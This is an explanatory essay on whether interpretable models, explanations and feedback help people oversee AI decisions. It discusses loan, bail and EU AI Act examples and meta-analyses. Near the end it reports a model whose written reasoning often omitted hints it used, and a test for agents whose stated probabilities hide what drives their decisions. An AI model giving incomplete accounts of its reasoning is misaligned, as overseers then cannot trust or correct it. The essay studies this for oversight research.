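Human oversight means that a person monitors an AI system and can question, correct or override it. On the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's web page, Herzog's group makes two separate claims that are closely related to oversight. One is that experts can check a simple model's rules and catch its mistakes. The other is that people need learning opportunities, such as feedback, to know when to follow AI advice, "when to question it, and when to override it".

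Separate evidence is needed to show that anyone who can read a model's rule will oversee it better, because this is an inference from Herzog and Franklin's argument that combines the two claims. An examiner who spends an afternoon studying the bank-failure tree may well find a bad threshold, but may still accept a wrong prediction about one bank when there are forty to review by Friday.

### Telling good advice from bad

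Suppose a loan officer judges 70 of every 100 applicants correctly, an AI tool judges 80 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 56 applicants and both wrong on 6. They will disagree on the other 38, where the tool is right on 24 and the officer on 14. The officer's value as an overseer depends on what she does with those 38.

If she can't tell good advice from bad and gives way to the tool half the time, she ends up with

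56 + 12 + 7 = 75 correct decisions

If she always gives way she gets 80, but then the bank could have used the tool without her. To beat 80, she has to give way more often when the tool is right than when it is wrong. For example, if she gives way in 80 percent of the cases where it is right and 30 percent of those where it is wrong, she gets

56 + (0.8 × 24) + (0.7 × 14) = 85

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) give the formula for this calculation in *Beyond AI advice*. They also analyzed 10 datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34 percent of the cases where it was right and 20 percent of those where it was wrong. At those rates, our loan officer would get about 75 applicants right, the same as when she chose at random. People could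 tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they changed their minds too rarely to benefit much.

Four of the datasets also included AI advice with explanations. Berger, Analytis and colleagues found no clear pattern in whether the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

Real overseers may have a harder job than these participants, whose AI was wrong in 23 percent of cases. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people checked an AI system's corrections of university exams. The organizers told them that institutions use AI only where it is very good at the task, which makes its remaining errors very hard to detect.

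### What European law expects of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, sorting job applications and grading exams. The overseer should be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when something goes wrong
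- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it

The original starting date for most of these uses was August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it. For uses such as credit scoring, the new date would be December 2027 at the latest.

An interpretable model clearly helps with some of this. The bank clerk with the points score knows exactly what "4 points" means, and she can see that the score leaves out savings. A stop button works equally well whether or not the model is interpretable. But she has to use her understanding case by case to notice errors, resist overreliance and override the score at the right moments.

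The law can't guarantee that a person will oversee an algorithm well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities, because people anchored on the number. A court that worked this way would appear to have human oversight, because a person would make every decision.

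### Overreliance on models that people can read

Several experiments suggest that a clear model can make oversight worse. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) gave some participants a clear model and others a black box. People who saw a clear model with few features were better at anticipating its predictions. But seeing a clear model also made people less able to detect and correct its large mistakes, seemingly because they had too much information to process.

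Skirzynski et al. defined overreliance more carefully, accounting for people's prior beliefs and working out how much reliance was reasonable given the information people had. Interpretable models still led to overreliance, and the amount varied between models that seemed equally interpretable. Skirzynski et al. call transparency "currently counterproductive" for getting people to rely on AI appropriately.

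The way a rule is written also makes a difference. Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, showed people one model in two logically equivalent forms, a points score and a list of conditions. As a list of conditions, the bank clerk's points score would become:

- lend if the applicant has missed no payments and has been in the job for two years, or
- lend if the applicant has missed no payments and the repayments are below a third of income.

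The points score and the list approve exactly the same people, but only the list makes it obvious that one missed payment always leads to a refusal. In the experiment, people relied more on the points score and made costlier errors with it. When the researchers replaced its whole numbers with fractional ones, which made it look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the list. The whole numbers may have made the score look more trustworthy than it was.

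These results are a serious problem for the idea that a readable rule is enough for good oversight. They are less of a problem for the claim that experts can find mistakes in the rule, because the participants were using a model to make decisions. The examiner in the bank example instead studies the tree, tests changes on past cases and corrects it before anyone uses it. An examiner could do this well and still rely too much on the corrected tree.

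Interpretable models can also fail to help people in the workplace. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment at a large fashion company for *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. As the title indicates, employees could make worse decisions with an interpretable model than with an uninterpretable one.

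### What explanations add

There is more research on explanations of opaque models, and it points to small benefits at best. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles. People who had AI with explanations did better than people with no AI by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who had AI without explanations by only 0.09 (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). Most of the benefit therefore came from the AI's predictions.

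Even the overall gain of 0.09 from explanations may be an overestimate. The gain was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias. In those with the lowest, it was 0.05 and not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

The kind of explanation made no significant difference either. The effect was 0.11 for explanations that listed the important features, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals. These results don't support the idea that counterfactuals are especially helpful, but they don't refute Franklin's proposal that counterfactuals are closer to boosts. Haag measured accuracy while people had the AI, and excluded studies that gave explanations after a task to help people learn for the next one. Most of the explanations were also post hoc, so the meta-analysis is weak evidence about simple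 models.

An average effect near zero can hide effects that cancel out. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), had 200 people classify prices with the help of an AI, with or without explanations of its individual recommendations. The researchers counted how often people gave up a correct first judgment for a wrong recommendation. People who found the system more transparent did this less often, other things being equal. But they also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result, and both were associated with giving up correct judgments more often. The study found no comparable effect on how often people replaced their own mistake with a correct recommendation.

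The researchers controlled whether people saw explanations but not how much they trusted the AI, so the links from trust and responsibility to errors are correlational. The responsibility finding is still worrying for oversight, because a reviewer who feels that the system is responsible for the decision has less reason to check it.

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found better results in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, where they gave heat maps to experts in the task. They reasoned that experts can compare what the AI responds to with their own knowledge. That may be why such explanations can help specialists more than the members of the public who take part in many online experiments.

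### Whether feedback would change the picture

Herzog and his co-authors respond to the discouraging results by arguing that most experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Berger and colleagues re-analyzed the 74 studies in a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. The original analysis looked for human–AI synergy, meaning that people and AI together do better than either alone. On average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two. Synergy tended to occur only where people were better than the AI to begin with, and explanations did not produce it.

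The typical study consisted of one session of about 30 cases, without practice. Participants saw the AI's advice and perhaps its reasons, but never learned the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave people the answers as they went along.

Berger and colleagues measured synergy with Hedges' g, which here is the gap between the human–AI team and whichever did better alone, in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. If the AI alone scores 80, the team scores 75 and the standard deviation is 10, then

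g ≈ (75 − 80) / 10 = −0.5

A positive g means synergy. These are the estimates, with 95 percent credible intervals in brackets:

| Studies | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Those with AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The clearest result is that people who got explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. People who got both did better than that baseline according to the estimate, but its interval includes zero. The difference between having and not having feedback, when the AI gave explanations, is about 0.60 (0 to 0.94). When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

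Herzog and Franklin think explanations help mainly when people can check them against results. A loan clerk who reads "refused because of missed payments" fifty times will find the reason plausible. If she also learns which of those applicants would have repaid, she may discover that missed payments are a poor reason to refuse people who have just changed banks.

This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Only four of the studies gave people both explanations and feedback, on tasks such as predicting reoffending and judging the tone of reviews. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so those with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. When Berger and colleagues adjusted for each factor in the original meta-analysis, one at a time, the direction of the effects stayed the same. They also examined three studies individually and found that people learned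 to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. They say that causal conclusions need experiments that vary the chance to learn.

The re-analysis doesn't separate interpretable models from post hoc explanations, so it also doesn't show that feedback would correct the overreliance that Skirzynski et al. found.

Good feedback is also hard to get at work. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning. A bank may wait years to see whether a borrower repays and, worse, it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could train its staff on old loans with known outcomes, but those include only people the bank accepted.

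### Combining judgments without giving advice

If people are poor at evaluating advice, an organization can stop asking them to do it. The hybrid confirmation tree, which Berger, Analytis and colleagues tested against ordinary AI advice, works like this:

1. A person and an AI judge the case independently.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

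The researchers simulated the tree using existing judgments. It was more accurate than people with AI advice in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It was also more accurate than people given advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. The main drawback is that it required a second person's time in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

The gain came from cases where the first person was wrong and the AI was right. The tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71 percent of these cases, while people who received advice changed their minds in only 34 percent. But when the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47 percent of the time, while people who received advice rejected it 80 percent of the time. People and AI often find the same cases hard, so a second person is likely to repeat the AI's mistake.

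As a result, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong. It was still more accurate on average because the AI was usually right. That may suit a clinic that wants as many correct diagnoses as possible, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants oversight mainly to stop the AI's errors.

The tree also depends on how well people judge without help. It did worse than explained advice in three comparisons, all on spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51 percent of the time. So boosting could make the tree work better. People using the tree also keep practicing, because they judge without first seeing the AI's answer.

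### Large language models

Herzog's group holds that opacity is the core problem for large language models, as it is for complex prediction algorithms. That seems right, since nobody can follow how a language model gets from a question to an essay. The group's remedy, preferring simple models, is much harder to apply to language models. The simple models that Herzog and Hertwig describe all predict or classify something, such as whether a bank will fail or a patient will return to hospital. If a bank uses a language model to pick out urgent complaints, it can test whether a six-item checklist does as well. But no checklist can draft a contract or write a computer program, so no simple model can replace a language model for open-ended work.

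Users instead have the model's own account of its reasoning. Many language models write out steps before they answer. Although these steps can look like a visible rule, they are output from the same opaque model and may not match what it computes. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the company's models, used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may differ, but an overseer can't assume that the written steps are complete.

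*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a way to check the probabilities that a model reports. If a reported probability contains everything the model uses to decide, then knowing its decisions should not help us predict the outcome any better. Suppose that, in a test on old loans, a language model gives each of 100 applicants a 30 percent risk of default, then approves 50 and refuses 50. Of these applicants, 5 of the approved and 25 of the refused had defaulted. The stated risk is correct overall, since 30 of the 100 defaulted. But the refused group defaulted five times as often, so the model's decisions must have drawn on information that its stated risks left out. An overseer who saw only "30 percent" could not tell why it refused one applicant and approved another. The test can detect that something is missing from the reports, but passing it would not prove that they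 are truthful.

People also have trouble judging an AI's answers on the questions where their help matters most. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment with 122 low-confidence questions, in which some participants saw the AI's two candidate answers. These participants adopted its suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong. The paper connects this to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check.

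Feedback is harder to provide here too. A programmer can run tests on code, but a lawyer who accepts a drafted clause may not learn for years whether it was bad. If the model acts as an agent and carries out many steps on its own, the overseer may have no single output to accept or reject. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the usual models of oversight assume a classifier whose output a human receives, whether that person approves each decision, handles exceptions or reviews overall performance.

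The group's advice still applies where a language model can help build a simple tool. A hospital could ask one to propose a readmission checklist, test the checklist on past patients, and then use it without the model. The staff could check every item, even though they couldn't follow how the model produced it.
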